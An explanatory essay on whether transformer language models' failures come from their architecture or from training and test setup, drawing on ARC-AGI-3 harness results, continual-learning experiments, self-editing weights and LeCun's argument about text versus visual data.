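Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that some ability is beyond the architecture. If the test is awkward or the training unsuitable, the model might have a 90% chance of failing even if the ability is within the architecture's reach, so a failure raises the 20% only to about 22%. If we have removed the other likely causes and reduced that 90% to 5%, the same failure raises the 20% to about 83%.

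### Checks that separate the causes

Researchers can bring f down by ruling out the other causes one at a time. The table gives six ways to do this.

| Check | Points away from the architecture | Points towards it |
|---|---|---|
| Restore memory, tools and thinking time | The model now succeeds, so the test setup was at fault | The model still fails, though its training may be the cause |
| Train the same architecture on the task | The new model succeeds, so the old training was at fault | It fails with plenty of data and several training methods |
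| Follow the failure across model generations | Errors shrink while the design stays the same | Errors persist while other abilities improve |
| Train a different architecture on the same data | It fails too, so the data or the task is the likelier problem | It succeeds where the transformer fails |
| Look for a theorem | None applies, or its assumptions don't hold | A theorem covers the model as people actually use it |
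| Test people under the same conditions | People fail too | People succeed, so the test is at least feasible |

If the model itself succeeds after it regains its memory and thinking time, or after new training, its architecture can do the task. The other checks matter most when the model still fails.

### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

In 2024, leading language models often answered that "strawberry" has two r's. Software had split the word into tokens, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", and the models received each token as a list of numbers that doesn't show its letters.

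Most of the difficulty in counting letters goes away if the model first writes them one at a time, separated by hyphens, because each letter then becomes its own token and the model can count them. A model that can run code can also count letters with a one-line program, but this is weaker evidence about the model because the program does the counting.

Different training would help too. A transformer that reads one letter per token should count letters easily, since softmax attention is well suited to counting. But English text has about four characters per token, so the same text would be about four times as long and full attention would need about sixteen times the computation, which gives developers a practical reason not to build models this way. Letter counting therefore resembles multiplication, which a small transformer learned once its training changed.

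Newer models correctly count the r's in "strawberry", but they could have memorised the answer, which is all over the web because the question became so famous. A made-up word such as "brelirrator" is a better test of whether models have improved at counting letters.

A different architecture trained on the same tokens would lack the same information about spelling. If it also failed, the tokens would be the more likely cause. Such comparisons need care because rival designs often come with their own training methods. TRM and HRM, two small models that pass their data through the same layers many times, did well on the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, but the repetition may not be the reason. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small ordinary transformer from scratch with a similar method, for an hour and a half on one graphics card. The transformer scored the same as TRM and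 HRM.

The data can differ as well. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program that uses no neural network and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. That is an achievement for such a cheap method, but they gave the program ready-made detectors for basic patterns, so its success doesn't show what a transformer could or couldn't learn from the puzzles alone.

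No known theorem rules out letter counting. Counting is in TC0, so the theorem about a single pass doesn't exclude it, and a model that spells the word out first uses more than one pass.

People would also fail to count the r's in "strawberry" if they had the word in a form comparable to a model's tokens. Someone who speaks fluent English but has never learned to read can explain what a strawberry is but can't count the r's in the word. The model's failure came from its tokens and training, and fixing it doesn't require changing the transformer's layers.

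### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of games without instructions, is a harder case because its tasks come closer to general intelligence. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and acts using some combination of five keys, an undo button and clicks on cells. Nothing changes until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so players need only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The opening level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Random play almost never wins beyond the opening levels.

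According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half for testing companies' models and half for an open competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less.

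The scoring rule affects what a low score means. Besides squaring the ratio of human to machine actions on each level, the benchmark caps that ratio at 1.15 and gives later levels more weight. For a game with n levels, where h and a are the human and machine action counts on level l, the score is

$$E=\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\qquad S_l=\min\!\left(1.15,\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^{2}$$

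An unfinished level scores zero, and a further cap stops fast play on some levels from offsetting unfinished ones. In a five-level game, the levels are worth 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score. A machine that matched the human action count on the first level of every such game and then got stuck would score 1/15, or 6.7%. The foundation also stops a machine once it has used about five times as many actions as a person. Finishing every level at that slowest pace would still earn about 4%. When the benchmark came out in the spring of 2026, the leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, which is too low for slow play alone to explain, so they were failing to finish most levels.

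### A player that forgot its plans

In May 2026, the foundation studied 160 game runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7. It found three systematic reasoning errors that could explain why both models stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Reading a model's working is a sensible way to look for the cause of a failure, but the transcripts alone may not show whether the fault began with the model or the harness. A harness that withholds information from a model will also make its reasoning look poor.

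GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8% in July, by far the best result of any AI model but very low by human standards. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether this result would come to seem unimportant once models had better memory or a better understanding of games with unknown rules.

A large part of Sol's difficulty came from the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI examined its attempts, Sol seemed as confused as its predecessors, spending a long time on each move and making little progress.

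The harness also discarded the oldest part of the record when the text passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 frames. A person takes about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so a model could lose the record of the level's beginning before reaching the end.

When OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. The tripling that OpenAI reported starts from this 13.3%, not from the 7.8%, which came from the private games.

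The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten testers completed each game, not that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's logs that the average tester scored 48%, so Sol with its memory restored was closer to ordinary human performance than the headline score suggested.

The human testers also had better conditions. They saw coloured pictures and remembered their earlier thinking, whereas Sol received each frame as text. Researchers could make the comparison species-fair in Firestone's sense by giving people pages of 4,096 symbols and making them forget their plans after every move, but few people would do well under those conditions.

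### Changing the model and changing the harness

We can use GPT-6 Astra's September results to separate, at least roughly, the effect of a better model from that of a better harness.

| Model and games | Standard harness | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, private games | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, private games | 62.7% | 99.9% |

With the standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra raised the score on the private games by 55 points. Giving Astra the better harness then added 37 points, nearly all that remained. On the public games, the better harness added 25 of a possible 87 points to Sol's score. Forgetting therefore explains nearly all of Astra's shortfall but less than a third of Sol's. Astra's later success suggests that a large part of the rest came from Sol's weaker training.

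The most widely quoted comparison was 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that this comparison changes both the model and the harness. But the article's title goes too far by crediting only the harness. If preserved reasoning were enough to win the games, Sol would have scored far more than the 38% it got with preserved reasoning on the public games, which are easier.

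The harness also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. ARC Prize ran Astra at several effort settings, which control how much it reasons before acting. With the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every setting from medium upwards, and Constantin reports 96.7% with effort set to none. This is probably because a model that keeps its earlier conclusions doesn't have to reconstruct them before each move. In the standard harness, the maximum-effort run also cost less than the medium-effort run ($26,098 compared with $48,090), because Astra needed fewer actions.

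A flat trend in test scores can be misleading. In the foundation's standard tests, successive OpenAI models scored 0.2% (GPT-5.4), 0.4% (GPT-5.5), 7.8% (Sol) and 62.7% (Astra), all within about six months. The scoring rule gives little credit for early levels, so it would have hidden much of any improvement under way in May, and an observer then could easily have concluded that OpenAI's models were making no progress.

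By December 2026, models from several companies scored at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It gives one figure per model without naming the harness, but the highest figures match the runs with preserved reasoning.

The standard harness still gave much lower scores, and it put the models in a different order. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 81.2% for Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore scores higher than Fable 5.2 when the models can keep their reasoning, but lower when they have to rely on their own notes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon fell even more, from 97.5% to 49.8%. The standard harness measures both the ability to work out a game and the useful skill of knowing which facts to write down. The score with preserved reasoning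 is therefore a better guide to whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, while the standard score is more relevant to jobs in which the model must leave good notes for a successor.

If these are GPT-type models, as seems likely, their success means no theorem can show that the architecture is incapable of playing games of this kind. The scores below 1% in the spring were due to the models' training and the test setup.

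### Reading too much into success

People can also make the opposite mistake of giving a model too much credit for a high score. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a program that has no intelligence but scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made. This is one reason the foundation never lists scores on the public games on its official leaderboard.

A model can benefit from leaked test material in less obvious ways. Puzzles in the foundation's earlier tests represent colours as numbers, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on them, the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor this code, but the model used the right colours in its reasoning. It had probably seen many such puzzles in training. This doesn't prove that it had seen the answers to the private puzzles, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes a way to do well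 without them. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, keep the solutions that a program verifies, and train on the reasoning behind them. A supposedly new puzzle will then closely resemble something the model has practised.

The foundation made its private games unlike the public ones to prevent this. But a company could commission thousands of original games and train on them. Outsiders know too little about Astra's training to rule that out.

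If Astra had practised on many similar games, its score would still show that a transformer can learn to play unfamiliar games of this kind, which is what we need to know about the architecture. But the score would be much weaker evidence that Astra can pick up any skill a person can, because few skills come with thousands of practice games. If the answers had leaked, a high score would show only that Astra could remember them.

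A harness can also supply some of the skill. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. It ran on a single graphics card, using a compressed version of an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The harness has the model test its guesses about a game in short bursts of moves. The model then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts to files that it can reread later.

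The model still had to work out each game's rules, and Frieder didn't train it on the test games. But a person devised the method of investigation, and one of the selected submissions switched after six hours to weights given extra reinforcement learning. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. The system is good evidence of what a modest model can do with expert help, but it doesn't show how much the model could do without that help.

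To find out how much of a success is due to the model, researchers can write new test items after its training has ended, or change the surface details of old ones while keeping the underlying problem. They can also put a weaker model in the same harness. If the score hardly changes, the harness probably accounts for most of the success. Sol and Astra pass this check, since they performed very differently from each other when both had their reasoning preserved. Researchers can also try the harness on unfamiliar tasks, which is how the foundation showed that a handcrafted strategy had helped Opus 4.6 on one game but not on another.

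### From games to real work

A model can pass all of these checks and still be poor at other things. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* argued that reasoning models could automate work in any field where the underlying model knew enough and there was an exact way to check answers. Programming often meets both conditions, because tests can show whether a program works. Games also provide an exact check, since a player can see when a level is finished. Much other work has no such check. A researcher, for example, has to judge whether a report is good enough.

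We therefore can't infer from a perfect score on the games how well a model would write such a report. Poor reports wouldn't establish an architectural limit either, because the cause could be the training. Much of the reinforcement learning behind recent progress uses problems with checkable answers, and it is harder to check automatically whether a report has picked out the right finding. If training on expert judgements of research reports removed the weakness, the cause would have been the training. If the weakness remained, and a model with a different architecture improved more when trained on the same judgements, the transformer architecture would be a more likely cause.

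A model may also do worse than an organisation's employees because it lacks their background. Someone who has worked there for two years remembers which of their earlier reports colleagues criticised, and why, but a model with fixed weights starts each task without that experience unless someone puts it in the context window. Researchers could test whether the model lacks ability or only background by giving skilled people from outside the organisation the same tasks, documents and amount of feedback.

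## Is learning after training beyond a model with fixed weights?

Continual learning means acquiring lasting new knowledge and skills while working, without losing old ones. People do it all the time. The objection is that a model with fixed weights can't, because it loses what it learns on a job when its context ends, and so it can't be generally intelligent.

### Sutton and Javed's case

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, is the best-known advocate of this objection. In 2026 he and a former student, Khurram Javed, started Oak Lab to build agents that learn from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview that year, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton complains that "the weights never change" while a language model talks to people, and finds it odd that anyone expects PhD-level expertise from something that has stopped learning.

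They argue that more training before release can't make up for this. Under what they call the big world hypothesis, the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains other minds. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and has to keep adjusting its approximation to the part it is in. For example, a model could read everything published about accountancy and still not know how a particular firm keeps its books.

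That is a good argument that a general intelligence must keep taking in information, but it doesn't show that the information has to end up in the weights, since the firm could give the model a manual. Javed has a better example of why the weights might have to change. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are can't walk at first, but they learn to over two or three years by watching their feet. It is hard to see how a written note could replace that practice.

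Sutton also puts the fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", a rough judgement not based on measurement.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave a stronger version in the summary of Sutton's view that he published with their 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*. Patel wrote that language models can't learn on the job, so continual learning will need a new architecture however much developers scale them. He was putting Sutton's view as favourably as possible, and argued in the interview that language models might instead be the foundation for learning from experience. Javed's milder diagnosis is that the gap is algorithmic. Javed thinks new learning algorithms would work on language models, provided that developers used them from the start of training. If so, only the training would have to change, and developers could keep the transformer.

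### Why new learning damages old skills

Changing a model's weights after release is easy, but learning new tasks makes the model worse at old ones. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) describes this problem, called catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights shows how learning a new answer can change an old one. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to answer 2 when the input is (1, 1), with both weights at 1. Now we train it to answer 3 when the input is (1, 0). The second weight doesn't affect this answer, so training raises only the first weight, to 3. The new answer is right, but the answer for (1, 1) is now 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

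The damage happens because the new example contains no information about the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would answer both questions correctly, and training on the two examples alternately would produce them. Developers do something similar in the original training by mixing examples of everything the model is meant to learn. They can also mix old examples into later training, but this takes a lot of computation when the model has a lot to preserve.

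*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) attributes forgetting to limited capacity, which forces a network to overwrite old knowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, because the two-weight network had enough capacity for both answers and still forgot one. But a model that kept learning for years would eventually run short of capacity.

A network that trains for long enough can also lose the ability to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024 by training networks on long series of tasks, such as telling apart new pairs of image categories. The networks learned later tasks less and less well, until they did no better than a shallow network. Sutton's explanation is that a new network's random weights give it a variety of units to build on, and ordinary training gradually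 uses up that variety. The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps introducing units with new random weights.

Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and would combine these new units with a separate step size for each weight:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i-\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

Here L is the loss on the new example and α_i is the step size, which determines how far weight i moves. The network would learn the step sizes too, so that new examples would barely change most weights. In the two-weight network, a tiny step size on w₁ would protect the old answer but also block the new one, so the method also needs new units. Sutton hopes to make the combination work within a couple of years, so "totally curable" is still a prediction.

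### Learning from context and saved files

A model can learn a good deal with its weights frozen, and what it learns can outlast its context. Frieder's competition system worked out unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games without any training on them. It recorded its discoveries in files, which remained when the context window filled up. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that continual learning can be a property of a system even if the language model inside it never changes.

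But a system can learn individual games without getting better at games in general. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) tested whether AI systems build on their experience from one puzzle to the next. Each system worked through a series of 200 grid puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule came up eight times, always with new grids and often after a long gap. For each puzzle, a system could request up to eight worked examples and submit up to eight wrong answers. It lost one point for each example or wrong answer, and all 16 points if it failed the puzzle.

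After the series, the researchers stopped all further learning and set 100 new puzzles based on the same 25 rules, and another 100 based on rules the system had never met. They compared its average spending, U, with the spending U₀ of an identical system whose memory they had wiped before every puzzle:

$$S=\frac{U_0-U}{U_0}$$

If the wiped system spent 8 points per puzzle and the learner spent 6, the share saved, S, would be 0.25.

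| System | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, own notes | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, notes by a stronger model, expert guidance | 0.34 | Nothing measurable |
| Qwen3.5-9B, weights trained along the way | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, own notes | 0.25 | Nothing measurable |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, own notes, expert guidance | 0.74 | 0.07 (within the margin of error) |

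The expert guidance was to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples and save it for next time. With this advice, notes worked very well on familiar rules. Without it, part of the problem was retrieval. GLM had recorded a rule for every task, but the harness showed it only six entries, chosen before the task was known, so the model saw the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions. As with GPT-5.6 Sol's deleted reasoning, much of the apparent failure to learn came from the harness.

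On new rules, however, no system that relied on notes improved measurably. Good notes on some rules could in principle have helped with others, because the puzzles all use the same basic operations. Changing the weights did help. Between puzzles, the researchers trained a small add-on to Qwen's weights to imitate what GLM would have done in the situations Qwen had reached. This raised the number of puzzles with new rules that Qwen solved, out of 100, from 18 to between 47 and 52. Some of this gain came from learning to use the harness, since untrained Qwen solved 31 with a simpler setup. When Qwen learned from two users' puzzles at once, with 50 rules between them, the saving on new rules rose from 0.29 to 0.40, but using four users' puzzles brought no further gain.

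This is the best evidence here for Sutton and Javed's view that lasting improvement has to go into the weights. Having a stronger teacher doesn't by itself explain Qwen's result, because GLM also wrote notes for Qwen, after solving 98% of the puzzles itself, and those notes didn't help with new rules. But a small model may just be bad at using notes. Most of the runs used fairly small models on the easiest of the three ARC tests, so it is still unknown how much a leading model could gain from its own notes.

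### Consolidating memories during "sleep"

Google Research's October 2026 announcement, *The sleep framework*, describes today's models as "largely static" once deployed. Behrouz and colleagues compare them to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep old memories but can't form new ones. Human memory normally differs from a folder of notes in that people can keep the benefit of an experience after forgetting its details. NVIDIA gives the example of a student who, years after a first lecture in machine learning, may not remember the lecturer's first word but still benefits from the intuition. Google's sleep framework is an attempt to give language models something similar by periodically moving what they have recently learned into more permanent weights.

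In the framework, some blocks of weights change often and others rarely. Before a fast-changing block overwrites what it holds, the software adds a few new weights to a slower block. It freezes the old weights and trains only the new ones until the enlarged model can do what the model could do before the overwriting. In the two-weight network, this would be like adding a third weight that affects the output only when the input is (1, 0). Setting it to 2 gives the right new answer, 1 + 2 = 3, without changing the old answer.

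In a second stage, called "dreaming", the model writes its own practice material about what it has just read. The software trains separate copies of the model on different pieces of this material, then rewards the model for writing the pieces that improved a copy's answers.

To test the whole method, the researchers gave a model short passages of text and later asked questions about them without showing the passages again. The table gives the share of correct answers after one passage and after 200.

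| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Training on the passages themselves | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method with self-written training data | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, ordinary transformer | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four levels of memory | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

Training on the passages themselves taught the model almost nothing. Most of the improvement came from self-written practice material, and removing the dreaming step lowered the score by 10 to 13 points. Replacing the ordinary transformer with one that had four levels of memory added only 0.8 points when the model learned one passage and 1.9 when it learned 200. An ordinary transformer with a better training method therefore achieved most of what the new design did. Even the best version got more than half the questions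 wrong.

The researchers also tested forgetting directly, using Manchu and Kalamang, two languages the models had not met in training. A model that learned only from examples in its context did reasonably well on one language, but lost most of its gains when it studied both in turn. A model with three consolidation stages did nearly as well with both as with one alone. That model used Hope, a design whose blocks update at different speeds, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary transformer would do as well. Two languages are also very little compared with what a person learns over a working life. Each sleep uses up some new weights in the slower blocks, so a model that learned for years would need ever more weights or have to overwrite existing ones.

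### Models that edit their own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the training step. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, its graded answers to practice mathematics problems, access to its own weights and 20 chances to run itself. The software blocked all normal training, so the model had to work out each change to its weights and write it as a short program.

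In one session, the model saw that it got 96% of its finished answers right, but that four out of five answers ran out of tokens before they finished. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, found a direction u in which they differed, and weakened that direction by 5% in two of its weight matrices:

$$W \leftarrow W-0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

This raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. In another session, it increased a single setting by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer, the less compute-intensive kind that hybrid models mix with full attention. That edit raised its accuracy on the same problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

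For now, self-editing is closer to repair than to learning on the job. The model diagnosed and fixed a fault in itself, but it didn't learn any new mathematics. It improved because it finished more answers. On one problem, the unedited model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. The sessions didn't build on each other, since each began with the original weights, and in five of the eight sessions with an independent check, the model withdrew its edit. Versions with 4 and 9 billion weights made edits that left them unable to solve any of the test problems. The largest gain also depended on linear-attention layers, which a pure transformer doesn't have.

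### Architecture, training and cost

The transformer architecture doesn't require fixed weights. A developer can keep training a transformer after release, and some do. Javed mentions Cursor, which updates the weights of its code-completion model, Tab, using data from its users. Javed objects that Cursor pools data from many people into one shared update, so no individual can teach the model something specific.

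The architecture imposes one limit, the size of the context window. Files let a model with fixed weights store more experience than the window holds, but the model still has to find the relevant passage and reread it. Forgetting and loss of plasticity come from the training method. They affect many kinds of neural network that learn by adjusting shared weights, so replacing the transformer with another such network wouldn't by itself remove them.

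Cost and product choices explain much of the rest. Storing a separate add-on for each customer would not be the main expense. For a weight matrix with 12,288 rows and columns, the width of GPT-3, a small add-on of the kind that Lenton and colleagues trained might contain about 390,000 numbers, compared with 151 million in the matrix itself. Checking all the add-ons would be harder. Sutton says that people now correct a model's knowledge during training and then freeze it. If every customer's copy kept changing, the company would be responsible for millions of models it had never tested. A single shared model avoids this, but Lenton and colleagues warn that what it learns from one user could reach another.

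To show an architectural limit, researchers would need a long series of tasks that a transformer can't retain under any good training method, while a different architecture of similar size retains them with the same data and methods. They would also need to train the transformer on all the tasks mixed together. If it learned them that way, suitable weights would exist, and the problem would be learnability, meaning that training on one task at a time couldn't find those weights. If it failed even on the mixture and the other architecture succeeded, the transformer's architecture would be the likely cause.

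Sutton's own alternative, a design called OaK, can't yet be tested as a rival. According to 胡 (2026), in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*, Sutton said in July 2026 that OaK could not yet be built and that AGI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years. The closest thing to the right experiment is Google's comparison of an ordinary transformer with one that has four levels of memory. The gap between them grew from 0.8 points to 1.9 as the number of passages rose from one to 200. If the gap kept growing over many thousands of passages, and better training didn't close it, there would be good reason to attribute it to the transformer architecture.

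## Does learning mostly from text leave out knowledge that intelligence needs?

However long a model keeps learning, it can learn only what its data contains, and Yann LeCun thinks text contains too little. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun left Meta because he considers large language models a dead end. At his new company, AMI Labs, he aims to build "world models", systems that predict how a physical situation will change.

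LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI. His best-known argument for this is that, by the age of four, a child has taken in as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. He repeats the argument in an interview described in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report of 30 November.

### Counting the bytes

LeCun says that a typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, and that nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 to 30 trillion. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 11 hours a day, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

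$$16{,}000\ \text{hours}\times 3{,}600\ \text{seconds}\times 2\ \text{MB}\approx 115\ \text{TB}$$

The two totals are therefore about equal, as he says. Some reports get the details wrong. The Decoder gives the optic nerve's rate as 20 megabytes per second, which would make the child's total ten times the 10¹⁴ bytes given in the same article. IT之家 reports that a person would need several thousand years to read the text, but it would take nearly half a million years at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

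If a child and a model have received the same number of bytes, the amount of data can't explain why the child learns to pour a glass of juice while the model learns to pass a bar exam.

Bytes measure storage space, and a signal can take up a lot of space while containing little new information. Uncompressed high-definition video takes about 187 megabytes per second, yet streaming services compress it to less than one, mainly because each frame is so similar to the last. The retina also compresses visual input before it reaches the optic nerve, but much repetition remains. By LeCun's count, a child who stares at the ceiling for an hour receives 7.2 gigabytes, as much data as 2.4 billion tokens of text.

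Text is compressible too. If a language model gives the correct next token a probability of 1/8 on average, software can use its predictions to store the text at about 3 bits per token instead of the 24 LeCun counts. Compression would shrink both totals, but nobody knows which would shrink more, because that depends on how much of a child's visual experience is predictable in principle.

The amount of information also matters less than what it is about. The sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude" takes about 50 bytes, but nobody could learn that fact by watching a kettle in one kitchen. But no written description of how firmly to hold an egg would help someone much if they had never held one.

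People who are blind from birth are the clearest evidence against judging what intelligence needs by counting bytes of visual data. They receive none of the 115 terabytes and still grow up to be generally intelligent. But they can touch, hear and move things, so intelligence may still need some contact with the physical world.

### Separating the claims

LeCun and others who doubt language models often run together several claims that would need different remedies.

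| Claim | What is at fault, if it is true | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Text leaves out much about the physical world | The data | Train on images, video and robot recordings |
| Predicting tokens is the wrong way to model continuous signals such as video | The training objective and the form of the output | Train the model to predict something else |
| Models need far more data than people do | Possibly the data, the training method or the architecture | Depends on the cause |

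The comparison with a four-year-old supports only the claim about data. It is an argument against training a transformer purely on text, but leading models also train on images and sound. Video is plentiful. YouTube has said that its users upload more than 500 hours of it every minute, which matches the child's 16,000 hours in about half an hour.

The claim about tokens could be more damaging to GPT-type models. Researchers can train a transformer to predict something other than tokens, but it would no longer be a GPT-type model. If LeCun is right about the training objective, GPT-type models may be the wrong route to general intelligence even if their transformer layers are adequate.

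### Predicting without the details

A language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. LeCun argues that this is impossible for video, because what may happen next is "basically an infinite list of possibilities", as The Decoder quotes him. He adds that researchers have tried and failed for 20 years to get models to understand physics by predicting pixels.

A language model can handle a huge number of possible texts because it predicts one token at a time. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 500-token page could be any of 50,000⁵⁰⁰ different texts. Software can divide images into tokens too, so the number of possible images doesn't by itself prevent a model from predicting them. The more serious problem is that a model that has to predict every pixel may use much of its training on details that can't be predicted. When a glass falls off a table, for example,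 anyone can predict that it will hit the floor and probably break, but nobody can predict where each splinter will land.

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. During training, software hides part of a video. A network called an encoder turns the visible part, x, into a list of numbers that describes it. A second network, the predictor, then tries to predict the list for the hidden part, y. Training reduces the difference between the predicted list and the actual one:

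$$L=\big\lVert P(E(x))-\bar{E}(y)\big\rVert$$

Here E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Ē is a copy of the encoder whose weights slowly follow the original's. The loss compares descriptions, not pixels, so the encoder can leave out the splinters. But if the encoder gave every video the same description, prediction would be trivial and the model would learn nothing. Updating the copy slowly, instead of training it directly, helps prevent this.

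Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* points to V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and colleagues at Meta published in June 2025, as a detailed example. The model learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then control robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. Given a picture of the goal, it predicted the results of many possible movements and chose the one that would bring it closest to the goal. Meta reported that it succeeded in 65–80% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and put them somewhere else.

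V-JEPA 2 shows that a model can learn a lot about movement by watching video, and then needs little robot data to use what it learned. It doesn't show that a token-predicting model would have learned less from the same video. V-JEPA 2 is also built from transformer layers, so its success isn't evidence against them.

### Language models that control robots

In July 2026, LeCun told a conference in Paris that language models are "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video or industrial sensor data. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he gave this as the reason we still have no domestic robots. Robots are a good test of his view because they have to deal with continuous signals and real objects.

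Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces how language models came to control robots. In Google's SayCan, from 2022, a language model could break "clean up the spill" into steps such as fetching a rag, but other software had to make the robot move. The next year, Google took a language model that could process images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to create RT-2, which produced the position and rotation of the robot's gripper as a series of numbers. Tokens can represent movement quite precisely. If software divides a one-metre range into 256 steps, each step is about 4 millimetres, and the model can choose a step as it chooses a word. Researchers call systems like RT-2 vision-language-action models. Some later ones generate movements with a separate module, so not all are GPT-type models in the strict sense.

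In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra proved able to direct a robot's movements itself, although OpenAI had released it as a general-purpose model. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first in a test that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis describes in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Each model controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task ten times in new rooms with different lighting and layouts.

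GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts, the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

Those failures look like what LeCun would predict, since clothes are soft and dishes are awkward to hold. But results on real robots suggest the difficulty isn't permanent. The robotics company XDOF tests models on 16 tasks with two-armed robots, repeating each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the average success rate rose from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier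 attempts.

This progress may come partly from new training data. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a firm that evaluates robots, compares language models' robot ratings with their scores on coding tests. The two usually rise together, because these models control robots by writing code. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, so its odds of beating a given rival are about nine times as high as expected. Playground believes the leading companies have begun to train their models specifically on robot control, though it says public results can't confirm this. If it is right, the earlier data did leave something out, as LeCun argues, but the companies supplied it without a new type of model.

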